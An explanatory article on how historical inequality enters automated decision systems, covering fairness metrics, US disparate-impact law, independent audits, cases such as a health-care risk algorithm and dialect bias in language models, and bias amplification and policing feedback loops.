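# Algorithmic Bias Rooted in Historical Inequality, and Independent Audits of AI Systems

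## What are algorithmic bias and an independent audit?

Algorithmic bias occurs when an automated system treats groups of people differently, or makes errors about them at different rates, in a systematic way that its stated purpose does not justify. Employers, banks, hospitals and police forces use automated systems to help decide whom to interview, lend to, treat or investigate. Most of these systems learn from records of past cases, and if those records come from a society that treated people unequally, the systems' decisions can reproduce that inequality. An audit is a systematic evaluation of a system against a stated claim or standard. It is independent to the degree that the auditors do not answer to the people who built the system.

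### From past cases to a decision

A hypothetical call centre loses many recruits in their first year and wants software to pick out the applicants who will stay. Its files on everyone it hired over the past decade record each person's previous jobs, distance from home to work, typing-test result, and whether they left within twelve months. These files are the training data. The model learns to predict the last item, whether someone left within a year, which is called the target.

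The model is a formula containing adjustable numbers, called weights. Training starts from more or less arbitrary weights. The computer runs the formula on the old files, compares each prediction with what the recruit did, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this until the formula fits the old files about as well as it can. If recruits with long commutes quit more often, the weight on distance grows without anyone having to write a rule about commuting.

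For a new applicant the formula yields a score, here the estimated probability of leaving within the year. A score is not yet a decision. The call centre must still choose a threshold, say 0.5, and reject everyone who scores above it. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 would turn more people away without any change to the model. (A large language model that ranks CVs has learned mainly from general text and not from one employer's files, but its user still ends up with a score or a ranking, and a cut-off.)

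The call centre wants good staff, but the target it predicts is early leaving, because its files record that. Early leaving is a proxy, a recorded variable that stands in for another, and many problems can arise where the two differ.

### One table, five measures

Suppose 200 people apply for a job, 100 from group A and 100 from group B. The groups differ in race or sex, so each is a protected group, meaning people who share a characteristic on which the law forbids discrimination. Suppose also that someone could know whether each applicant would stay if hired. A real employer never learns this about the people it rejects.

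| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Would leave within a year | 20 | 40 |
| – of these, rejected | 14 | 28 |
| Would stay | 80 | 60 |
| – of these, rejected | 6 | 12 |
| All rejected | 20 | 40 |
| All invited to interview | 80 | 60 |

An auditor can use these counts to calculate the measures that most audits rely on. As in medicine, a "positive" means that the system flags the person as having the predicted trait. The trait here is leaving early, so a positive result is bad for the applicant.

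| Measure | Meaning in this example | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | Share of applicants who get an interview | 80/100 = 80% | 60/100 = 60% |
| Impact ratio | Selection rate divided by that of the most selected group | 80/80 = 1 | 60/80 = 0.75 |
| False positive rate | Share of would-be stayers whom the system rejects | 6/80 = 7.5% | 12/60 = 20% |
| False negative rate | Share of would-be leavers whom the system lets through | 6/20 = 30% | 12/40 = 30% |
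| Positive predictive value | Share of rejected people who would have left | 14/20 = 70% | 28/40 = 70% |

The impact ratio is used in an American rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), federal enforcement agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. Adverse impact means a substantially lower selection rate for a protected group, whatever the intent. Group B's ratio of 0.75 is below the 0.8 threshold, and four more interviews for group B would raise it to 0.8.

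This test is crude. If eight of ten applicants in one group and six of ten in the other get interviews, the ratio is again 0.75, but one more interview for the second group raises it to 0.875. The rule also compares only the rates of the favourable outcome. An employer that passed 98% of group A and 80% of group B would still pass the test, with a ratio of 0.82, although group B's rejection rate would be ten times group A's.

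The company that sold the software could defend it with the lower rows of the table, which show that its rejections are right 70% of the time in both groups and that it misses the same share of leavers in each. A member of group B who would have stayed can answer that the system rejects people who would have stayed more than twice as often in group B as in group A. Both are reading the table correctly. Their measures conflict because the two groups leave at different rates, and only a perfect model would remove the conflict.

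### Bias in statistics, discrimination in law

Statisticians use "bias" more narrowly, to mean that an estimate misses the truth in the same direction on average. A bathroom scale that adds a kilogram to everybody is biased in this sense but wrongs no group. Conversely, suppose that people in group B leave the call centre twice as often because supervisors harass them. A model that predicts their departures accurately has no statistical bias, but it disadvantages future applicants from group B because of that harassment. Whether the call centre's purpose justifies that disadvantage is a matter of judgement and cannot be determined from error rates.

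US employment law distinguishes between disparate treatment and disparate impact. Disparate treatment means using group membership in the decision, for instance by setting a stricter threshold for group B. Disparate impact means applying a neutral rule that has unequal effects, as a rule about commuting distance might if the two groups live in different parts of town.

The second idea entered the law with *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* in 1971. The employer required a high school diploma or a passing score on a general intelligence test. Neither requirement was significantly related to doing the job well, and both disproportionately excluded Black applicants and employees. The lower courts had found no intentional discrimination, but the Supreme Court held that good intentions did not excuse requirements that worked as "built-in headwinds". Seven years later, four federal agencies adopted the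 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which contain the four-fifths rule. The guidelines treat a selection procedure with an adverse impact as discriminatory unless the employer has validated it.

A low impact ratio can therefore support a discrimination claim but does not settle it. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) describes the procedure. A rejected applicant must first show that a particular practice caused the disparity. The employer may then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective practice with a smaller disparity, often called a less discriminatory alternative. The EEOC, the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, discussed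 how these requirements may apply to selection tools that use AI in *Title VII and AI* (2023).

Whether unequal outcomes should count as discrimination is now openly disputed. In June 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the US government on the law from within the Justice Department, concluded that the Guidelines are unconstitutional. Its main argument is that nearly every job qualification has a disparate impact on some group, so an employer who fears liability for unequal outcomes alone has reason to decide by race to avoid them. The office's example is New Haven, Connecticut, where the fire department could either promote based on an exam in which white firefighters had done better and risk a suit, or discard the results because of who had passed. On this view, a disparity matters only as a way to detect hidden intent, and almost any rational hiring practice should count as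 job-related.

The best reply is still the reasoning in *Griggs*, that a pointless requirement excludes people just as firmly when an employer adopts it innocently. This reasoning is even stronger for learned models, because a formula has no motives to uncover and its owner may never have looked at its effects. The existing test also doesn't penalise employers for unequal numbers alone, since they can defend a practice by showing that it is job-related. But defences cost money, and New Haven did discard its exam, even though the Supreme Court later ruled that the city had no strong basis for expecting to be liable. The pressure that the office describes is therefore real, but its extent depends on how hard it is to prove that a practice is job-related.

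The opinion did not change the statute. Christopher Patrick, an employment lawyer quoted in SHRM's *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional*, pointed out that private plaintiffs can still bring disparate-impact claims. The EEOC has also proposed rescinding the Guidelines. In October 2026 the proposal was with the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, and the National Law Review reported that the official agenda projected an effective date in January 2027. Even if the Guidelines are rescinded, the ratio has a use outside enforcement. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) gives the four-fifths rule as an example of a precise standard against which an auditor can assess a hiring tool.

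### What makes an evaluation an audit

*Auditing AI* (2026), quoted in Diakopoulos's *Auditing AI Behavior* (2026), defines an audit as "a rigorous and systematic evaluation" of the claims, expectations or standards that apply to a system. For the call centre, the claim might be the vendor's promise that the software predicts equally well for both groups, and the standard might be the four-fifths rule. Birhane and colleagues add that the auditor must examine an identified system, be operationally separate from the engineers who made it, and aim to hold someone to account. A paper on the mathematics of fairness is not an audit by that definition.

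The audit method came out of research on discrimination in housing and jobs. Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014), in *Auditing Algorithms*, trace the first audit studies to economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development in the 1970s, while Mökander (2023), in *Auditing of AI*, dates such studies to the 1950s. In a well-known later study, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers similar fictitious résumés under white-sounding and Black-sounding names, and the white-sounding names were 50% more likely to get a callback. This is a paired test, which compares two cases that are identical except for a signal of group membership. Sandvig and colleagues proposed using the method on the algorithms of internet platforms. One precedent was SABRE, the flight-booking system in which American Airlines favoured its own flights until US regulators ordered the disclosure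 of its sorting criteria in 1984. Sandvig and colleagues argued that disclosure would seldom be enough for modern platforms, because even experts cannot tell what complicated code will do by reading it, and its behaviour depends on the data it receives. They preferred to feed a system inputs and study the outputs. They also saw that the politics would change, because the early housing studies estimated how common discrimination was without judging individual landlords, whereas an audit of an algorithm usually targets one company, which can fight back.

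The word "audit" also comes from accounting. According to Mökander, modern financial auditing began in 1844, when the British Parliament required company directors to give investors audited statements. A company under financial audit has to hand over its records. But audits of AI typically happen from the outside, without the company's cooperation, as the computer scientist Danaé Metaxa explains in Penn Engineering's *Opening AI’s Black Box* (2026).

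Audits can be divided into three types by the auditor's relationship to the audited party. In a first-party audit, the developer examines its own system, ideally through staff who did not help build it. In a second-party audit, a contractor or client examines the system, such as a consultancy hired by the vendor or a call centre checking the product before buying it. In a third-party audit, an outsider with no contract with the audited party examines the system, such as a university laboratory that submits invented applications to see which ones pass.

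Many writers divide audits only into "internal" and "external", and they disagree about where paid outside auditors belong. Birhane and colleagues call any auditor with a contract internal, including those required by the European Union's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms that describes these auditors as independent. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) reserves "internal" for a company's own audit team. It counts recognised audit firms as external, along with notified bodies, the organisations that EU states designate to check whether products meet the rules. The same consultancy doing the same work would therefore be internal under one definition and external under the other. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* notes that "audit" in a law may mean anything from a self-assessment to a rigorous review by independent experts with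 access to the data. When an audit is described as independent, it helps to ask who chose the auditor and who paid, since payment may affect what an auditor looks for and reports.

Audits also differ in when they happen. A system passes through six stages, shown here for the call centre:

- **Problem choice:** managers decide to predict early leaving.
- **Data:** they assemble the files of past recruits.
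- **Training:** the computer fits the weights to those files.
- **Testing:** developers try the model on files that it has not seen.
- **Deployment:** the call centre sets a threshold and begins to reject people.
- **Monitoring:** staff track whom the system rejects and how the recruits fare.

A first-party auditor can step in at any of these points. Outsiders usually arrive after deployment because, as Diakopoulos observes, they can examine a system earlier only if the company invites them or the law requires it. Verma and colleagues warn that if auditing starts only after a system is in use, repairs may come late and unnoticed harm can spread in the meantime.

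## How does past inequality enter a system that is never told anyone's race or sex?

A model can reproduce a racial disparity without a column for race, because it learns from the results of decisions made by people who usually knew everyone's race. Supervisors knew it when they wrote performance ratings, and so did police officers when they made arrests.

Barocas and Selbst (2016), in *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, explained to lawyers how past inequality enters a model without anyone intending it. They followed the steps of defining the problem, gathering examples, choosing which details to record about each person, and dealing with details that correlate with group membership. Suresh and Guttag (2021), in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm throughout the Machine Learning Life Cycle*, divide the process into seven sources of harm. Three concern the data. Historical bias is inequality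 in the world that the data record accurately. Representation bias means the data include too few people from some group. Measurement bias means a recorded variable is a poor proxy for what it is meant to measure. The other four arise when developers build, test and use the model.

Suresh and Guttag use two invented cases to show why "the data are biased" is too vague a diagnosis. A medical researcher finds that her model misses more heart attacks in women than in men. She adds records of women who had heart attacks, and the model improves. A co-worker's hiring model rarely rates women as suitable lab technicians. He also adds records of women, but the model does not improve, because it learns from ratings by people who underrated women, and the new records contain the same kind of ratings.

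### Predicting the wrong thing

Many American health systems run care-management programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so the health systems use commercial software to find the patients who need them most. By industry estimates, they apply such tools to roughly 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one widely used product without naming its manufacturer, which a news report in the AI Incident Database identifies as Optum.

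The researchers had data that outsiders rarely get. They could see the software's inputs, its scores, and the later health and medical costs of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The inputs came from the previous year's insurance claims and included age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs, but not race. The software was trained to predict each patient's total medical spending in the following year. For the programme, the hospital automatically identified patients with scores above the 97th percentile and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

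At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score. But an auditor who compared predicted costs with actual costs would have found almost nothing wrong, because among patients in the top 5% of scores, care cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients.

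Both results were possible because the hospital's Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the study had insurance, so a lack of insurance cannot explain the gap. Obermeyer and colleagues point to obstacles that come with poverty, such as transport and childcare, to how doctors treat Black patients, and to how much those patients trust their doctors. They cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to Black or white doctors. The patients assigned to Black doctors accepted more of the recommended preventive care. Whatever the causes, a model that predicts spending accurately will underestimate the needs of people on whom the health system spends too little.

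To estimate the size of the effect, the researchers simulated a fairer selection. They took the healthier white patients just above the cut-off and swapped them with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of those automatically selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This figure measures the gap in the original scores, and no hospital could simply install the swapping procedure, which relies on knowing how ill everyone turned out to be. For a more practical comparison, the researchers trained three new models on the same kinds of inputs, changing only the target:

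| Target | Black share of the highest-risk 3% | Share of all spending in that group | Share of all active chronic conditions in that group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the target nearly doubled the share of Black patients. It also made the model worse at finding expensive patients, which matters to a hospital that runs the programme to save money. But total cost was an odd target even for a hospital that cared only about its budget, because these programmes save money mostly by preventing emergencies, and they increase spending on things like primary care. The doctors' involvement did little to correct the scores. The patients who enrolled were 19.2% Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at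 random among those with similar scores.

The researchers took no money from the manufacturer and contacted it only after finishing their analysis. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own national data from 3,695,943 patients and got the same result: Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The two teams then kept the inputs and the training process but replaced the target with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions. This was a test on past records, so it doesn't show that anyone's care changed. In 2019 the new target was still experimental, and the teams were continuing an unpaid collaboration to bring the improvements into the product.

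In written testimony to the EEOC in 2015, Barocas and Selbst pointed out that an employer who wants software to find "good" employees must first define "good" in measurable terms. Reasonable people will disagree about the definition, and each definition can affect protected groups differently.

### Labels that depend on other people's conduct

Even a well-chosen target can produce a biased model if its labels, the values recorded for it in past cases, are biased. Some labels are plainly opinions, but the computer, as Barocas and Selbst put it, "necessarily takes its training examples as ground truth". If an employer has consistently rejected applicants with degrees from women's colleges or historically Black colleges, a model trained on those decisions can learn to do the same. If supervisors have marked down disabled workers who perform as well as their colleagues, a model trained on those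 ratings will learn to predict that disabled workers will perform worse.

Another label, arrest, depends on the police as well as on the person arrested, although it looks like a plain fact. Suppose that two districts each have 1,000 residents, and that 100 people in each commit an offence during the year. Police patrol the first district more heavily and arrest 40 of the offenders there, compared with 20 in the second. A model trained on these records will estimate a 4% risk for residents of the first district and a 2% risk for residents of the second, although the same share of people offended in both. Testing the model on next year's arrests will confirm its predictions as long as the patrols stay the same.

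Suresh and Guttag's real example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates whether a defendant will re-offend. Data for such tools often use arrests as a proxy for crime. Because police patrol minority communities more heavily, the same number of arrests corresponds to a different amount of crime there than elsewhere. COMPAS had a higher false positive rate for Black defendants than for white ones, which Suresh and Guttag attribute to the poor proxy.

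That explanation is plausible, but the error rates cannot establish it. False positive rates can differ between groups even when every label is correct, as they did in the call-centre table. And if "re-offended" means "was arrested again", the error rates are calculated from the same flawed records as the predictions. To separate the effects of policing from differences in offending, an auditor needs evidence from outside police records, such as surveys that ask people about offences they have committed or suffered.

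Medical records have the same problem. They show whether a doctor diagnosed a condition, not whether the patient had it, and doctors miss some conditions more often in some groups. Suresh and Guttag mention racial and gender disparities in diagnoses that involve assessing pain.

### Missing people and missing details

Training adjusts a model to reduce its total error. A group that makes up 5% of the training records contributes little to that total, so the model can fit the other 95% well and still do badly on that group. Barocas and Selbst imagine an employer with a few excellent older employees whose credentials differ from those of its many excellent younger ones. A model is unlikely to learn what distinguishes the older ones because it has so few examples. Past exclusion makes this worse, since an employer's records describe the people it hired and not those it turned away.

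Researchers have widely used ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million labelled photographs, to train image-recognition models. About 45% of its images came from the United States, 1% from China and 2.1% from India. A model trained on it was significantly worse at recognising some subjects, such as bridegrooms, in photographs from India and Pakistan. If the test data has the same gap, it can hide the problem, as happened with face-analysis tools that performed badly on dark-skinned women. More photographs from underrepresented countries would help, as more records helped the heart-attack model.

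Sometimes the data cover enough people but record too little about each one. Employers give great weight to the reputation of an applicant's university, although it may reveal little about skill at the job. If members of a protected group attend prestigious universities less often, employers will overlook capable people in that group more often. A work sample or a longer assessment could identify them but costs more, so Barocas and Selbst doubt that employers will always pay for the detail needed to judge everyone equally well.

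### Why deleting the race column leaves the disparity

The call centre might try to prevent discrimination by deleting race from its files. Suppose it had recruited 100 people from each group, and 20% of group A and 40% of group B left within a year. As in the earlier example, harassment by supervisors fully explains the difference. Where people live has no effect on whether they leave, but the two groups mostly live in different parts of town.

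| District | Recruits from group A | Recruits from group B | Left within a year | Share who left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 80 | 20 | 16 + 8 = 24 | 24% |
| South | 20 | 80 | 4 + 32 = 36 | 36% |

Even without the race column, the model gives southern applicants a score of 0.36 and northern ones 0.24, because recruits from the south left more often. If the call centre rejects everyone above 0.3, and new applicants live where the old recruits did, it will accept 80% of group A and 20% of group B. The impact ratio is 0.25, far below the four-fifths threshold. With the race column it would have been zero, since every member of group B would have scored 0.4 and been rejected. Deleting race reduced the disparity in this example but left most of it in place. It also created a new error, because the call centre now rejects the 20 members of group A who live in the south for a risk they do not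 share.

Adding more inputs restores much of the information lost by deleting the race column. District alone identifies a recruit's group correctly 80% of the time. Suppose the files contain a second, equally accurate clue, such as the applicant's school. When both clues point to group B, the applicant belongs to group B 94% of the time. The gap between the two groups' average scores grows from about 7 percentage points to about 11. More clues would move it closer to the 20 points that the race column would have produced, and real files can contain hundreds of them.

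Barocas, in *How Machines Learn to Discriminate* (2019), uses the term "redundant encodings" for relevant information that also reveals group membership. One check is to delete the race or sex column and train a second model to predict it from the remaining columns. If the predictions are accurate, the information is still there, although that alone does not show that the first model uses it. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, describes a more direct check, which is to predict each person's group from how much each input raised or lowered that person's score. This can expose unequal treatment even when overall selection rates match, for instance when a model favours a group on one input and penalises it on another.

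Removing the variables that hint at race, as well as race itself, is hard because many of them are useful for prediction. Evolv, which sold software for predicting staff turnover, found that the distance between home and work was one of the best predictors. American neighbourhoods are segregated, so Evolv knew that this distance could correlate with race, and it removed the variable. Barocas and Selbst report that other companies kept it, and see no obvious rule for how strong such a correlation must be to cause concern, or how useful a variable must be to justify keeping it.

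The problem is especially serious in criminal justice. Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus, in a 2020 article reprinted in Stoyanovich and Wood's *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, consider an algorithm for parole decisions that omits ethnic origin but uses the number of previous offences. That number may reflect biased policing. A developer who excludes every such variable may have almost no data left.

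A prejudiced employer could also deliberately look for proxies for race or sex and use them to conceal discrimination. Barocas and Selbst think this is technically possible but less of a concern than accidental discrimination. Employment discrimination is already so hard to prove that such an employer would gain little from the effort.

### Associations learned from text

Language models learn by predicting words in vast collections of text, which have no race column to delete. This teaches them which words and styles of writing tend to occur together. Researchers first saw this effect in word embeddings, an older technique that represents each word as a list of numbers based on the words that appear near it. Suresh and Guttag cite a study in which embeddings trained on text from a particular decade reflected that decade's biases about women and ethnic minorities.

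In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) tested whether dialect alone could bring out racial stereotypes in language models. They gave 12 versions of GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 short texts in African American English or standardised American English, and asked about the writers without mentioning race. One text began "I be so happy when I wake up" and another began "I am so happy when I wake up".

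The five adjectives that GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5 linked most strongly to African American English included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid". All three were also among the top five that Americans chose for African Americans in surveys from 1933 and 1951. The models' answers were much more favourable when researchers asked about African Americans openly. In GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the leading adjectives were all positive when the question named the group and all negative when only the dialect revealed it. OpenAI had trained these two models with human feedback, a method that favours answers people rate highly. This training had evidently changed the answers to questions about race without removing the negative associations with the dialect.

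Hofmann and colleagues then asked the models to match the writers to occupations. The average score was −0.046, where zero means no preference and negative numbers mean a preference for standardised English. The models associated African American English least with jobs such as professor, psychologist and economist, and most with jobs such as cook, soldier and guard. In invented murder cases, they chose the death penalty more often for defendants whose statements were in African American English. These tasks were artificial, so the results show the direction of the bias but not how many people would lose a job because of it.

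Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025), in *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, found a weakness in the paired texts. The originals were tweets, and the online workers who rewrote them in standard English were told to correct punctuation and remove emoticons. Many also removed swear words without being asked. A search for common swear words found more of them in the original than in the rewritten version in over 10% of pairs. Some of the measured prejudice may therefore be a reaction to informality or swearing, but probably not all of it. Hofmann and colleagues got similar results from texts that were not translations of each other, and they found negative associations for each grammatical feature they examined separately, such as "finna" for the immediate future. They also tested other dialects and deliberately garbled text, and neither explained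 the results.

Harvey and colleagues also tested Rufus, Amazon's shopping chatbot, which was already in use. It gave lower-quality answers to questions written in minority dialects of English, and typing errors made the difference larger. A customer could therefore get worse service even if the chatbot never produced insulting language.

Stereotypes about age are easier to check against facts than stereotypes about character. Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025), in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, compared online portrayals of workers with the US census. The census shows no systematic age difference between working women and men, but online media present women as younger across occupations. The study covered 1.4 million images and videos and nine language models, according to Dylan Walsh's account for UC Berkeley. In one experiment, which Nature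 Asia (2025) summarises, ChatGPT wrote 40,000 résumés for 54 occupations under 16 male and female names. It made the women 1.6 years younger on average, a small gap that has no basis in the actual workforce. When the researchers asked it to evaluate the résumés, it rated older men above the women.

*Reinforcing intensive motherhood* cites a UNESCO report in which language models associated women with home, family and children, and men with business, income and careers.

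None of these experiments tested the leading models of late 2026, so they cannot show how strong such associations are now. The associations may not disappear by themselves, because Hofmann and colleagues found that neither larger models nor human feedback reduced the prejudice against dialect, and newer models still learn from text that people wrote.

### Inaccurate records and unequal conditions

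Many of the cases so far involve data that misdescribe people. Medical bills understated how ill Black patients were, and the portrayals of working women got their ages wrong. The remedy is to measure better, by choosing a different target, labeling more carefully, or checking against an outside source. Collecting more of the same records only makes the wrong answer more precise. But if the data leave people out, collecting more can be the right remedy.

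Neither remedy works when the records are accurate. In the call-centre example, members of group B really do leave more often, and perfect records would show this even more clearly. Suresh and Guttag suggest over-sampling or under-sampling some cases so that the training data no longer reflect existing inequality. But the model would then predict departures less accurately, and someone has to decide that the loss is worthwhile. The call centre could also leave the model alone and stop the harassment, which would remove the cause of the disparity.

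The hospital's bills correctly showed what insurers and patients had spent. They became misleading only when the software used them to judge need, so an auditor has to know what a variable is supposed to represent before deciding whether it is wrong.

Barocas and Selbst similarly distinguish models that are "not good enough" from models that are "too good". US employment law can, at least in theory, deal with a faulty model, because an employer cannot easily defend it as job-related. It has more trouble with a model that correctly predicts a job-related trait that is unevenly distributed because of past inequality. An employer may well be able to validate such a model, that is, show that it is job-related.

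Some people would not call the second kind of model biased. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) defines historical bias as a relevant variable's dependence on a sensitive characteristic when "in principle it should not" depend on it. Whether it should is a moral judgement that no dataset can settle. The same work describes an opposing worldview, WYSIWYG ("what you see is what you get"), in which measured differences between groups are real and are legitimate grounds for unequal decisions.

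There is a good case for leaving accurate predictions unchanged. The reason a borrower's income is low does not affect whether they will repay. A lender who understates the risk out of sympathy may leave that borrower with a debt they cannot afford. A single employer cannot undo decades of housing segregation, and if it adjusts scores by group to compensate, it may commit disparate treatment. Altering predictions can also hide the inequality from people who could reduce it.

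But an accurate score does not determine what an organisation should do with it. The hospital gave its highest-risk patients extra help, whereas the call centre rejects its highest-risk applicants when it could offer them a different supervisor. Rejecting them makes applicants from group B suffer for the employer's own misconduct, even if the score is accurate. The case for acting on an accurate prediction is weakest where the organisation caused the underlying inequality or could serve its purpose in a less harmful way. It is strongest where neither is true and a mistaken prediction would hurt the person it was meant to help, as with the unaffordable loan.

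## When does a system make a disparity larger than it was in the data?

In the call centre's files, 20% of group A and 40% of group B left within a year. A model that flags the same percentages reproduces that disparity, while one that flags 10% of A and 60% of B enlarges it, which researchers call bias amplification. Only part of the second model's disparity comes from the records. The rest comes from how people built or use the system, so they may be able to remove that part without better records.

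### How a cut-off enlarges a small difference

Suppose 66% of photographs of people cooking show women, and a program has to identify the cook's sex from pictures too blurred to reveal it. If it always answers "woman", it is right 66% of the time. If it answers "woman" at random for 66% of the pictures, it is right only 55% of the time (0.66 × 0.66 + 0.34 × 0.34). A developer who wants accuracy will prefer the first program, which turns a 66/34 split into 100/0. That program may correctly estimate a 66% chance of a woman in every picture, but a 50% cut-off distorts the split by turning every estimate into the answer "woman".

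The call centre's model based on home district also enlarged a disparity. The two groups' leaving rates were 20 percentage points apart, but their rejection rates were 60 points apart because the cut-off rejected everyone from the south.

A system enlarges a disparity more when it has weaker evidence about each case. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) trained an image model to judge whether the average expression in a set of 12 faces was more sad or more happy. Half the sets were in fact more sad. When the researchers gave the model correct labels but switched 3% of them, so that 53% were "more sad", the model also judged 53% of sets to be more sad. When they gave it random labels, 53% of which were "more sad", it judged every set to be more sad.

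### Measuring amplification

The best-known measurements come from Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*. They trained a model to identify the activity in a photograph and who was doing it. About 66% of the cooks in the training pictures were women, but the model labelled 84% of the cooks it identified in new pictures as women. The gap between women and men therefore grew from about 33 percentage points to 68.

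Cooking was an extreme case. Zhao and colleagues measured overall amplification by taking the sex more common for each activity in the training data and calculating how much its share rose in the predictions. The average rise was 5 percentage points across 212 activities, and fewer than half of the activities showed any amplification. In a second model, which identified objects, the average rise was 3.6 points. The researchers then required the predictions for each activity or object to stay close to the training proportions, which removed 40.5% of the amplification for activities and 47.5% for objects, with almost no loss of accuracy.

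Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, found several faults in this measure. It treated ovens as a male object because men made up 56% of the people pictured with them. But the object dataset contained about 2.5 times as many men as women, and ovens were more common in pictures of women than in pictures of men. The measure also failed to separate errors about objects from errors about gender. Men's share of the people with keyboards had risen from 70% to 83% because the model labeled women at keyboards as men, even though it reported too few keyboards in pictures of men.

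Their replacement measures each direction separately. To see whether a person's sex distorts the model's reading of the activity, one compares how often the activity occurs in each group with how often the model reports it. Suppose that 75% of the women in a set of pictures are painting and 25% of the men, and that the model reports painting for 90% of the women and 10% of the men. Both rates have moved 15 points further in the direction of the original difference, so the amplification is:

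½ × [(0.90 − 0.75) + (0.25 − 0.10)] = 0.15

A negative result would mean that the model had reduced the difference.

Wang and Russakovsky also noticed that the object model labelled 75.6% of people as men when 71.2% were. They moved the cut-off until the overall proportion of people labelled as men was correct, and amplification on the original measure fell from 0.040 to 0.001. Zhao and colleagues' more elaborate method had reduced it only to 0.021.

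A system with no amplification can still be unfair. In the first call-centre table, the number of people rejected in each group equals the number who would have left, because the wrongly rejected stayers and the overlooked leavers cancel out. Amplification is therefore zero, but the false positive rates still differ between the groups. Wang and Russakovsky found the same pattern in COMPAS, a tool that predicts re-offending, with almost no amplification at nearly every cut-off but a large gap in false positive rates. Amplification appears when the errors do not cancel out. *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026) describes how this can happen in automated essay scoring, when a model gives undeserved high marks mostly to fluent English speakers and undeserved low marks mostly to pupils still learning English.

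Whether a system amplifies a disparity also depends on the baseline. One language model that Wang and Russakovsky tested amplified the link between occupations and pronouns when compared with an equal split between "he" and "she", but not when compared with US employment statistics.

### Why some models amplify more than others

Causes are hard to isolate in real photographs, so Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, created artificial groups. They divided ordinary photographs into two classes and inverted the colours of some, so that the inverted pictures formed one group and the rest formed the other. By inverting more pictures from one class than from the other, they could set exactly how strongly group and class were correlated.

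Amplification occurred mainly when the group was easier to recognise than the class. Early in training, the model learned to detect inverted colours because this reduced its errors fastest. It did well on pictures that fitted the correlation and badly on the others. With more training, it learned to recognise the objects, and amplification declined. When the researchers had the model predict inversion instead and used the objects to define the groups, early training reduced the bias.

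Small models amplified bias because they could learn little beyond the easy clue. Very large models also amplified it, because they could learn both clues and used group membership to become more confident. Beyond a certain point, more training data reduced amplification. One reason, already identified in *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* (Leino, Black and colleagues, 2018), is that training on too little data gives too much weight to many weakly informative inputs. Removing some of those inputs reduced the bias without reducing accuracy.

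Hall and colleagues tested only image models with two groups and two classes. Still, hiring seems closer to the case where a model enlarges a disparity, because a name or address can reveal an applicant's group, while a CV shows little about how well that person will work.

Inherited bias is harder to distinguish from added bias in language models, which often learn in several stages. *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (2026) compared a medical language model's associations with those in the medical records it was trained on. It reports a contradiction rate of 65.6%, rising to 80% for Black patients, and concludes that the model generated most of the bias itself. But ClinicalBERT's developers started with a model already trained on general text, so an association that the medical records do not support may have come from that text.

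### Patrols that produce their own evidence

In all these experiments, the training data stayed the same. In a feedback loop, a system's decisions shape the data it is later trained on, so even a small distortion can grow.

Lum and Isaac (2016) tested this possibility in *To predict and serve?* by applying PredPol's published algorithm to police records of drug crime in Oakland, California. The company's software told police where to patrol. Its algorithm, adapted from models of earthquake aftershocks, temporarily raises the predicted risk near each recorded crime. For comparison, Lum and Isaac used a national health survey and a simulated population of the city to estimate where drug users lived.

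Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city, but two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the rest of the city. The algorithm would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups used drugs at similar rates. Up to this point, it had only reproduced the disparity in the police records. The researchers then assumed that officers would find 20% more crime wherever the software sent them, and added those crimes to the data. The gap between the predicted crime rates in the targeted places and elsewhere grew day by day.

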